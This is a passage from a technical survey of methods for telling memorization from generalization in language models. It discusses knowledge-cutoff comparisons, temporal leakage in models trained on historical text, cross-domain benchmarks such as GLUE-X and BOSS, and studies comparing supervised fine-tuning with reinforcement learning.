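*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that a model may rely on outdated knowledge even when its prompt contains the correct text, or may follow a text that is wrong. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) describes a design that can separate these failures by asking the model for the current recommendation under three conditions: with no background, with only the earlier recommendation, and with the earlier recommendation plus evidence from the updated guideline.

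If a model answers incorrectly with no background but correctly when given the new evidence, its memorized knowledge is outdated, but it can use the text it is given. If it still answers incorrectly with the evidence, it isn't using that evidence properly. If it answers correctly with no background but incorrectly after seeing the earlier recommendation, it relies too heavily on the supplied text.

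Web access also weakens the protection that later text offers against memorization. Even if a question is newer than the training data, a model that can search the web may find the published answer key.

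## Using cutoff dates to separate memory from skill

A model cannot have memorized problems published after its knowledge cutoff. If a model without web access solves 60% of the problems from before its cutoff but only 45% of those from after it, it may have solved some of the earlier problems from memory. Testers can make this comparison even when the training data is secret, because they need only the cutoff and the problems' publication dates.

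As in any temporal test, the drop could also come from harder problems, new terms and facts, changed answers, or the kind of drift that Thomas and colleagues found within the training period. When there are few problems per month, chance alone can produce a drop of several points.

Testing a second model with a later cutoff rules out some of these explanations. Suppose model A's training data ends in October 2023 and model B's in July 2024. On problems published before both cutoffs, A scores 60% and B 65%. On problems from the first half of 2024, which are new only to A, they score 48% and 63%. If the later problems were only harder, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts, but A lost 12 points and B lost 2. The 10-point difference probably comes from material found only in B's training data, which could be the problems themselves or other text from those months.

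### Stated and effective cutoffs

Both comparisons depend on where the training data really ends, and the cutoff a developer states is an unreliable guide. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches what the model has learned. They estimate it without access to the training data:

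1. Collect monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. Discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values for each month and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

Three models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. RedPajamas, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, was trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 but had its lowest perplexity on versions from 2019. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org from its training data, but the model still had a clear minimum around January 2020 because the data included copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites.

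Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data and found two causes. New web crawls contain a lot of old text, including outdated copies of articles. The filters that remove duplicates also miss copies that differ slightly, so many old versions of an article can remain alongside the newest one.

The gap between a model's stated cutoff and its latest training data can also differ between subjects. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training data of OLMo 2 for exact passages from the US Federal Reserve's policy statements and minutes. The most recent document they found was from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

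A model may have memorized items dated after its effective cutoff. RedPajamas, for example, trained on the 2023 copy of Wikipedia, even though older versions outweighed it. To select items that the model cannot have memorized, a tester needs the latest date in the training data, preferably with a few months' margin. The effective cutoff is the better guide for selecting items that the model probably trained on. If a tester uses the stated cutoff for both, the earlier group can include items that the model never saw, which makes the drop look smaller or more gradual than it is.

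### LiveCodeBench and its rewritten problems

Jain, Han and colleagues built *LiveCodeBench* (2024) around this comparison and reported clear drops for several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Thomas and colleagues also used this growing set of programming problems.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, checked whether these drops depend on the wording of the problems. They had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite the 400 problems published between May 2023 and March 2024, telling it to change the names, setting and test-case values but keep the algorithm and difficulty. For example, a problem about the brackets "(" and ")" might become one about "[" and "]". GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop on the rewritten problems.

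The drop in scores disappeared after o4-mini rewrote the problems, which suggests that the models had recognized the wording of the earlier ones. If the drop had come only from harder algorithms in the later problems, it should have remained. But recognition explains the result only if rewriting lowered the scores on the earlier problems. If it raised the scores on the later problems instead, o4-mini may just have stated them more clearly. Zhang and colleagues chart the scores by month without giving averages, and they do not discuss which scores changed. Their three examples of rewriting are classic exercises that circulated long before May 2023, so they are a poor guide to how o4-mini rewrote new contest problems.

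A similar test with multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia gave a less clear result. Rewording the questions reduced the drop after the cutoff from 2.7 to 0.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 7.6 to 5.0 points for GPT-4o mini, and turned GPT-4's 1.0-point drop into a 2.8-point rise. A drop is expected on questions about news even without contamination.

### Questions generated from dated papers

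The main experiment in *Test of Time* used scientific papers from arXiv, a site that records the date each paper was posted. Zhang and colleagues collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. The model o4-mini used theorems from these papers to write questions, each with a single right answer that takes more than five steps to reach. GPT-4.1 removed trivial and duplicate questions, and people rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690. This left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months.

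They tested eight models without web search, two with different cutoffs from each of four developers. The table shows each model's average monthly accuracy before and after its cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Physics, before | Physics, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Oct 2023 | 21.1% | 22.7% | 32.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | 21.8% | 26.2% | 33.0% | 35.8% |
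| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Aug 2024 | 21.6% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | 33.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | 15.1% | 15.5% | 24.4% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Aug 2024 | 14.3% | 16.8% | 19.2% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | Oct 2023 | 31.3% | 36.2% | 49.1% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 36.8% | 40.5% | 48.8% | 50.4% |

Scores averaged 2.19 points higher after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78. Most of the rise came from physics, where the average increase was 3.6 points and every model scored higher. In mathematics the average increase was 0.8 points, and two models scored lower. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 pairs of scores as independent. All eight models answered the same questions, so easier questions in later months would have raised all their scores together.

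Models did better on papers that appeared after their training ended, which training cannot explain. Zhang and colleagues call the rise a puzzle and suggest that arXiv may now contain more trivial papers, which lead to easier questions. If so, the easier questions could have hidden a small benefit from memorization. For example, average scores would rise by two points if the later questions were two points easier and memorization had no effect, but also if they were four points easier and memorization had added two points to the earlier scores.

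### Fill-in-the-blank questions from the same kind of paper

Zhang and colleagues then removed five meaningful terms from each paper's abstract and asked models to fill them in. A language model judged whether each answer matched the missing term. They ran this test on 400 papers from their own set and, with other models, on the papers behind RealMath. Scores on RealMath, an earlier benchmark of generated questions, had not fallen after the cutoff either.

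| Model | Papers | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | RealMath | 33.9% | 30.0% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | RealMath | 48.1% | 42.9% | −5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RealMath | 45.1% | 41.5% | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | *Test of Time* | 49.7% | 49.0% | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | *Test of Time* | 40.0% | 37.7% | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | *Test of Time* | 34.2% | 32.7% | −1.5 |

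All six scores fell when graded by the judge, but Llama 4 Scout's rose by half a point when graded by BLEU. The last three drops are weak evidence individually because, with 2,000 blanks per model, the standard error of the difference is a little over two points, about as large as the biggest of the three.

A drop on these questions does not prove that the models had memorized the abstracts. Newer abstracts contain newer terminology, and Lazaridou and colleagues showed that models get worse at predicting text the further past their training period it was written. A model that had never trained on any of the papers could therefore still do worse on the later blanks.

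### Tracing answers to training documents

To look for recall more directly, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much a training document affected a particular answer without retraining the model. For a training document z, the estimate is

influence(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer given the question, and L is the loss on the training document. The gradients ∇f and ∇L are the directions in which a small change to the weights would raise f and L fastest. G describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and λI is a small term added to keep the calculation stable. The score is high if counting the document more heavily in training would have made the answer more probable.

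Researchers chose 40 arXiv papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2 7B and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one generated question from each. They then ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by influence. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases and was always in the top three. For the generated questions, it ranked first in 17.5% and in the top three in 25%.

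An abstract with missing words depends much more on its source paper than a generated question does. Part of the difference may reflect shared wording, since the version with missing words still repeats most of the abstract. The generated questions also depend on their sources, because the right paper ranked first more often than the once in 10,000 times expected from a random ranking. The exact percentages are uncertain because the analysis covered only forty papers and one fairly small model. The analysis did not check whether the influential papers helped the model answer correctly.

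If scores do not drop after the cutoff, this can show that memorization gave the model no large advantage on the questions tested, provided there are enough questions and they are equally difficult in every period. That is often what a tester wants to know, but it applies only to questions of the same form. A model could pass a test of generated questions and still have memorized much of the original benchmark. The training data may also have contained the source material, because the questions may be worded so that remembering it gives little help.

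### Baselines that cannot know the answer

Even a model that cannot have learned an answer may do better than chance. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They measured performance by the AUC, which here is the chance that a model scores a random quarter of strong growth higher than a random quarter of weak growth. A model that guesses would have an AUC of about 0.5.

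Arunkumar and colleagues used ChronoGPT as their baseline. It is a family of small models, one for each year, trained only on text from before the end of that year. The 2011 version had an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, whose outcomes could not have been in its training data, and 0.64 on all quarters since 2000. The researchers attribute this to general expectations about dates and eras that happened to fit. A tester who compared a modern model's AUC with 0.5, the score expected from guessing, would count this kind of luck as memory.

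They therefore compared seven modern open models with ChronoGPT versions whose training data ended before the year in question. Six of the seven scored higher, which is better evidence that these models remembered which years had strong growth. But comparing scores before and after a model's own cutoff, as *LiveCodeBench* does, was inconclusive. For five small models with fixed cutoffs, the difference in AUC between outcomes they could and could not have seen ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and every confidence interval included zero. The test had only 100 quarters, many in runs of similar growth, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

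### talkie, a model trained on text up to 1930

Researchers can use a model with an earlier cutoff instead of searching for recent uncontaminated problems. Almost every modern benchmark is new to a model trained only on text from before 1931. The largest such model described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published up to then are in the public domain in the United States.

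The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but on text from the web. Because the two models are the same size, comparing them shows the effect of the training data.

Levine and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned nothing about digital computers can write Python programs. They gave problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, to models trained on old text and to web-trained models of the same design. The models were also given a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 tries per problem and solved it if at least one program was correct. The models trained on old text did far worse than the web-trained ones but improved slowly with size.

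All of their correct programs were either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or small modifications of an example in the prompt. The most impressive one decoded a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by copying it and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The scoring makes that hard to judge, because a model that made the right change in only 3% of its tries would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. The share of tries that succeeded would be more informative. The test does show that a model can produce a working program in a language it never trained on by adapting an example. Python is out of distribution relative to talkie's pretraining data, but much less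 so relative to the examples in the prompt.

On standard benchmarks, talkie did worse than its twin on average, though the two did similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from a different mix of subjects and from scanning errors. In their experiments, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The web-trained twin may also have memorized some benchmark questions, which would make talkie look worse by comparison.

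On older material the order reverses, and talkie does better than its twin. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 and checked whether a model gave the right answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. The base version of talkie was right on 39.5% of the questions about missing phrases and sentences, compared with 18.2% for its twin, and on 44.0% of those about knowledge and inference, compared with 34.1%.

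Here talkie may have memorized the answers, because many of the source texts come from a public collection of digitized Harvard books that its creators also drew on. Underwood and colleagues found no sign of memorization in four modern models, which restored none of the missing names in passages from 16 of the books. They did not run this check on talkie.

### Bits per byte before and after the cutoff

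In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. To check whether it had learned anything about later events, they collected 2,344 short event descriptions from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and measured how well several models predicted them.

Models with different tokenizers divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so their perplexities are not comparable. Luo and colleagues used bits per byte instead:

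bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 · number of bytes)

NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the whole description. In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. A 100-byte description with an NLL of 85.6 has 85.6 / (0.693 · 100), or about 1.235, bits per byte. One of the same length with an NLL of 111.2 has 1.604. These bits-per-byte values are TypewriterLM's averages for events before and after its cutoff. Over 100 bytes, the difference of 0.369 adds up to 36.9 bits, which makes the second description about 130 billion times less probable.

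The table includes two other models trained on old text (GPT-1900 and TimeCapsuleLLM) and a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison. Luo and colleagues report separate event counts for the old-text models only in a related test that used 1,744 of the events, so those counts are minimums.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before | Events after | Bits per byte, before | Bits per byte, after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
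| talkie | 1930 | at least 719 | at least 1,025 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | at least 576 | at least 1,168 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | at least 498 | at least 1,246 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | at least 394 | at least 1,350 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 2,306 | 38 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Llama has the highest ratio, but its figure for later events rests on only 38 descriptions. The averages by decade are more useful. For the models trained on old text, they start to rise around the cutoff, while Llama's stay flat or fall slightly towards the present. This suggests that descriptions of recent events are not harder to predict in general. However, Llama is an imperfect control because it very likely trained on the same Wikipedia timelines.

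A model can have a low ratio even if no later text got into its training data. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio, but it also predicts events before its cutoff badly, which leaves less room for a rise. Part of the rise in all the old-text models may come from the wording, because each scored text ends with the year of the event. A model trained on text from before 1914 would assign a low probability to the digits "1964" whatever the event was.

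### Leakage from later text

Temporal leakage occurs when the training data includes text from after the intended cutoff. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. Levine and colleagues report that it also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They had filtered the corpus with a classifier that detects anachronistic word sequences, but some misdated modern documents, or old books with later introductions and footnotes, evidently got through. Newer scanning software based on language models can also insert modern facts into old texts.

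Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to periodicals that their catalogue dated by the first volume. Information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 in one version of the model probably came from a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789. An answer about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 probably came from a series on mineral resources that began in 1882.

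They also asked the models to explain each event and give its year. The best version of TypewriterLM was correct for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it, or about one event in 1,168. The second figure is weak evidence against leakage, because a model that recalls so few of the events it probably trained on would also fail to recall most leaked ones. By the same standard, the chat version of talkie recalled 34.5% of earlier events and none of the later ones, which is stronger evidence that leakage is limited, although the Roosevelt answer shows that it exists.

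Fine-tuning can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to produce example conversations, and after this training an earlier version wrote in the style of online lists. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only responses made of common function words and words from a historical source passage. The version before fine-tuning is the safer choice for testing what a model can do without modern text.

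How much leakage matters depends on the test. A few post-war introductions would hardly help a model write Python, but they could spoil a test of whether it can predict the events of the 1930s.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger successor, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September their announcement still listed it as planned. In a later project, *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and measured how much later text remained after filtering. Later text in the part of the corpus drawn from a library of transcribed literature made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of all the training data, and most of it was modern translations of older works. Checking publication dates in the catalogue helped little, and caught none of the 13 scans that the Internet Archive had filed among its modern lending books.

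Kocur also compared the three models with two modern Polish ones, placing words from the period and words from after 1918 in matching sentences. The largest of the three, with 349 million parameters, needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for the later words than for the period words, while the modern models showed no such gap. It predicted the period words better than both modern models did, but the later words worse. Sentence difficulty cannot explain this reversal, because harder sentences would be harder for every model.

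## Testing on inputs from other domains

A text can also be unfamiliar because of its domain, regardless of its date. For example, a company might train a classifier on product reviews and then use it on tweets. A cross-domain test measures how much worse the classifier does on the new domain. The main difficulty is making sure that only the domain changes.

### Setting up a cross-domain test

A tester can proceed as follows:

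1. Name the source domain, which is the reference distribution, and the target domain.
2. Keep the task the same in both, including the label definitions, the prompt and the scoring rule.
3. Check that the domains really differ, using one of the distance measures described earlier, and search the training data for near copies of the target items.
4. Score the model on held-out items from the source and on items from the target.
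5. If the target has training data, train the same base model on it and score that model on the same target items. Have people answer a sample too.

Step 5 shows how much of a drop comes from harder items. Write S→T for the score on the target of a model trained on the source, and so on. Then

(S→S) − (S→T) = [(S→S) − (T→T)] + [(T→T) − (S→T)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the loss from having trained on another domain. Suppose the review classifier scores 90% on reviews and 70% on tweets, while a classifier trained on tweets scores 78% on tweets. Of the 20 points lost, 12 come from tweets being harder and 8 from the change of domain. The "oracle" models in the LENS study of user groups and places served the same purpose as the classifier trained on tweets. If the target's training set is small, T→T comes out too low, and the loss from the change of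 domain looks smaller than it is.

### Labelling rules that differ

Suppose the people who labelled the reviews called a mixed opinion neutral, while those who labelled the tweets chose whichever feeling was stronger. If 15% of the tweets are mixed, a model that applies the first rule perfectly scores only 85% on the tweets. Its errors come from concept shift, though they could be mistaken for a failure to generalize.

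Training a model on the target doesn't expose this problem, because that model learns the target's labeling rule. The mismatch then ends up in the second bracket, where it is mistaken for performance lost by changing domains. A better check is to have people relabel about a hundred target items by the source's rule and count how often the label changes. Errors concentrated between the same two classes are another warning sign.

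Question answering has a similar problem, because datasets differ in how long answers should be and how people wrote the questions. Human F1 scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD, the Wikipedia question set that Jia and Liang attacked, and NewsQA, which uses news articles. A model trained on SQuAD can therefore be expected to score lower on NewsQA even if it reads perfectly.

### SQuAD rebuilt on news, Reddit and Amazon text

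Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, avoided such mismatches by making their own target datasets. They repeated SQuAD's procedure on four kinds of text: other Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passages in length and gave crowd workers the same instructions, interface and time per task. Each new set has 7,938 to 10,065 questions. They then ran more than 100 models that other teams had submitted to SQuAD's public ranking.

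The new Wikipedia set is the control. Scores on it differed from the original scores by only 1.5 F1 points on average, so repeating the procedure had little effect on scores. Scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on news, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. For comparison, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500.

| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
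|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF, an older model | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

People scored 3.0 points lower on Amazon text than on the original SQuAD, but they also scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia set, which serves as the control. Between the new Wikipedia set and the Amazon text, people lost 0.3 points, BERT-Large lost 10.0 and BiDAF lost 20.3. Since the Amazon questions were barely harder for people, the models' losses must come mostly from the change of text.

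It remains unclear why the text matters so much. About a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions required world knowledge to match them to their passages, compared with 8% of the SQuAD questions. But when Miller and colleagues adjusted for this, answer type and sentence structure, they could explain little of the drop. Training on more varied data sometimes helped. The best system trained on six question-answering datasets beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon, though many others trained that way showed little or no gain in robustness.

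The size of the drop can also depend on the scoring rule. On the news questions, XLNet's F1 fell by nearly 10 points, but its exact-match score, which gives no credit for an answer with one word too many, fell by 40. Much of the exact-match drop probably came from answers that started or ended in the wrong place, since the F1 score shows that XLNet usually found the right words.

### GLUE-X and the meaning of a label

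Making new datasets is expensive, so later benchmarks mostly reuse existing ones. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the training sets for eight tasks in the GLUE collection and paired them with 13 test datasets from other sources. The best of the 16 models they ranked, RoBERTa-large, averaged 86.6 on GLUE and 65.1 on the new tests. Every model lost between 25% and 28% of its original score.

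Yang and colleagues required each test dataset to have the same types of label as the training set, but labels such as "yes" and "no" can mean different things in different datasets. GLUE-X takes models trained to recognize paraphrases and tests them on entailment data, where the question is whether one sentence follows from another. "A dog is asleep on the sofa" entails "An animal is asleep", but the two are not paraphrases, so a model that has learned what a paraphrase is would answer "no" and be marked wrong.

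The scores for individual tasks fit this explanation. After training on film reviews, RoBERTa-large scored 95.0 on reviews from three other sources, where "positive" and "negative" keep their meaning. After training on the two paraphrase sets, it scored 53.4 and 59.4. The mismatch may not explain the whole difference, because HANS, one of the test sets for the paraphrase tasks, was also designed to mislead models that rely on words shared between sentences. Still, the average drop in GLUE-X is a poor estimate of how much a change of domain lowers scores.

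### How BOSS chooses its datasets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, had a different complaint about earlier benchmarks, which was that their targets were too similar to their sources. A common pairing was SST with IMDb, both of them film reviews. Their own benchmark, BOSS, follows three rules:

- The source dataset must be large and varied.
- Each target must come from a different kind of source and have a low similarity to the source dataset, measured by the cosine between the two datasets' average embeddings.
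- Among the remaining candidates, the one on which a source-trained model does worst takes priority.

For sentiment analysis, Yuan and colleagues started with seven datasets. They ruled out two as the source because these had only positive and negative labels, with no "neutral". They chose Amazon reviews, which cover 29 product categories. A model trained on these scored 90.9% on Amazon, 92.7% on IMDb and 89.3% on Yelp, but 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on tweets (SemEval) and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model. They used the last three datasets as the targets.

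Because mismatched labels cause large drops, the third rule's search for large drops tends to select datasets with mismatched labels as well as difficult text. For example, Amazon's neutral reviews presumably had middling star ratings, while a neutral tweet may just report a fact. BOSS scores therefore describe difficult shifts and don't predict the drop on a typical new domain. Several of the target datasets are also adversarial, so BOSS mixes two settings that this report treats separately.

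BOSS has 20 datasets covering five tasks, with one source and three targets for each task. Yuan and colleagues compared small models fine-tuned on the source with large models given only a prompt containing instructions and a few source examples. The table shows accuracy or F1 for the small models and for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with scores on the three targets averaged.

| Task | Fine-tuned, source | Prompted, source | Fine-tuned, targets | Prompted, targets |
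|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Finding names in text | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models scored higher on every source dataset, but the prompted model scored higher on the target datasets in four of the five tasks, possibly because fine-tuning ties a model to the source's labelling habits. Yuan and colleagues also replaced the examples in the prompt with examples from the target dataset. This changed little for sentiment, and on tweets it lowered text-davinci-003's score from 68.9 to 65.1. On NewsQA it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 50.4 to 56.6, probably by showing the model what an answer should look like. The small change for sentiment is only weak evidence that the datasets' sentiment labels agree,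 because a few examples may not be enough to teach a labelling rule.

The other possible reason is that the large models had trained on the target datasets, which are all public. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

### Changing the rules of a card game

If nobody can identify a large model's source domain, a tester can create one by training the model further on one kind of problem, then testing it on another. The reference distribution is then the data used in this further training. Most such studies since 2025 compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In RL, it produces its own answers, and rewarding the successful ones makes them more likely in future.

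*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave this debate its main slogan. The team trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision on two tasks. In the first, the model uses arithmetic to make 24 from the numbers on four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions ("north") and was tested with relative ones ("left"). The prompt always stated the rule in force, so every question had one right answer and the change was a covariate shift.

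The table gives the share of card problems solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the new rule.

| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The same pattern appeared when the pictures, rather than the rules, changed between training and testing. Training on black cards with RL raised the model's success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while training with SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

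The results for RL are less striking than those for SFT. RL gained 3.5 points on the text version of the card task. Its gains also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. Under the new rule, RL gained 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.5 with one. RL worked only on models that had already had some SFT. Without it, RL failed completely because the model's answers were too disorganized to earn rewards, but RL could not undo the harm from too much SFT either.

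"Memorizes" is also a loose description. Chu and colleagues define memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but these tests don't measure that. A model that still counts kings as 10 has kept a rule and may apply it to cards it has never seen.

### Replies to "SFT memorizes"

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced SFT's failure and looked for its cause. They suspected that the model had learned to ignore the rule because it was the same in every training prompt. To test this, they gave the model a new rule but marked its answers by the old one. A model that ignores the new rule should still score well.

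They also tried two changes to the training data, varying the rules in the prompts and writing out the reasoning in the answers. The table shows the share of card problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved.

| Training | Rule from training (face cards = 10) | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | New rule, marked by the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| SFT, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
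| SFT, written-out reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 0% |
| SFT, both changes | 97% | 93% | 89% | 0% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 0% |

The 68% in the first row is convincing evidence that the model ignored the new rule and played by the old one. A second task, a box-pushing puzzle, gave the same result. Qwen2.5 7B solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles. When the moves were given new names, it solved none, but it scored 93% when its answers were marked by the old names.

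Lin and colleagues say varied prompts resolved the problem, but on Chu and colleagues' test, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, training on varied rules alone reached only 6%. The improvement there came from written-out reasoning. Varied rules also bring the training data closer to the test, so the second row measures a smaller shift than the first.

The comparison with RL is less convincing. The written-out reasoning came from a model that had been trained with RL on the same task, and Lin and colleagues picked each method's best version by its average score on the tests. Their RL run with Llama on the box puzzle solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles, so the training had probably gone wrong. SFT can clearly do much better than the slogan suggests, but these experiments don't show that it can replace RL.

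### From mathematics to other subjects

A new value for the king is a small change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone, once by SFT on solutions from a larger model and once by RL. Their transferability index compares relative gains:

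ΔR = average over a group's benchmarks of (new score − old score) / old score

TI = 100 · ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means the other group gained half as much as mathematics in relative terms, and a negative index means its performance fell. For four benchmarks that need little reasoning, the index was +29.3 after RL and −41.2 after SFT. In a survey of more than 20 public models, those trained with RL also had higher indices.

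Relative gains exaggerate changes from a low starting point. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, RL raised the score from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182% that makes up 88% of the group's total. Without CoQA, the index after RL would be 4.6 instead of 29.3. The model probably scored so low before RL because it answered in the wrong form, not because it could not understand the passage.

The losses after SFT raise the same doubt. On HaluEval, where a model must judge whether a text contains invented facts, the score fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Guessing "yes" or "no" would be right about half the time, so the model must mostly have failed to give a readable answer. That is a failure for anyone using the model, but it doesn't show that the model lost the knowledge.

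Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model by SFT on similar data for eight passes and reached 72.8% on HaluEval. After a single pass, they too found poor transfer. Scores outside mathematics often fell before they recovered. By the end of training, the model had improved from 37.5% to 55.1% on *LiveCodeBench* programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA science questions. Its responses became very long early in training and shortened as the scores recovered.

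Repetition, which usually increases memorization, helped here. With the number of training steps fixed, a model trained for eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000 examples. But the benefit had a limit, as with Ruan and colleagues' over-memorized model. Sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate lowered scores on most benchmarks, including mathematics.

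The content of the examples mattered less than one might expect. Training on worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised the GPQA score to 53.0%, presumably because the model picked up general habits such as checking its steps and abandoning approaches that fail. Training on poor solutions to real mathematics problems lowered the score to 38.4%. Ren and colleagues also found that the model complied with harmful requests more often after SFT on long reasoning, which a test of reasoning alone would miss.

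The amount of data can also affect the comparison. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually learns from several attempts at each problem and SFT from one solution. In their experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, RL on mathematics raised the average on twelve other benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did about as well when it had as many examples as RL, about 138,000, including about 98,000 with wrong final answers. SFT did better than RL when 90% of its examples came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger one, a mix that still requires training a model with RL first.

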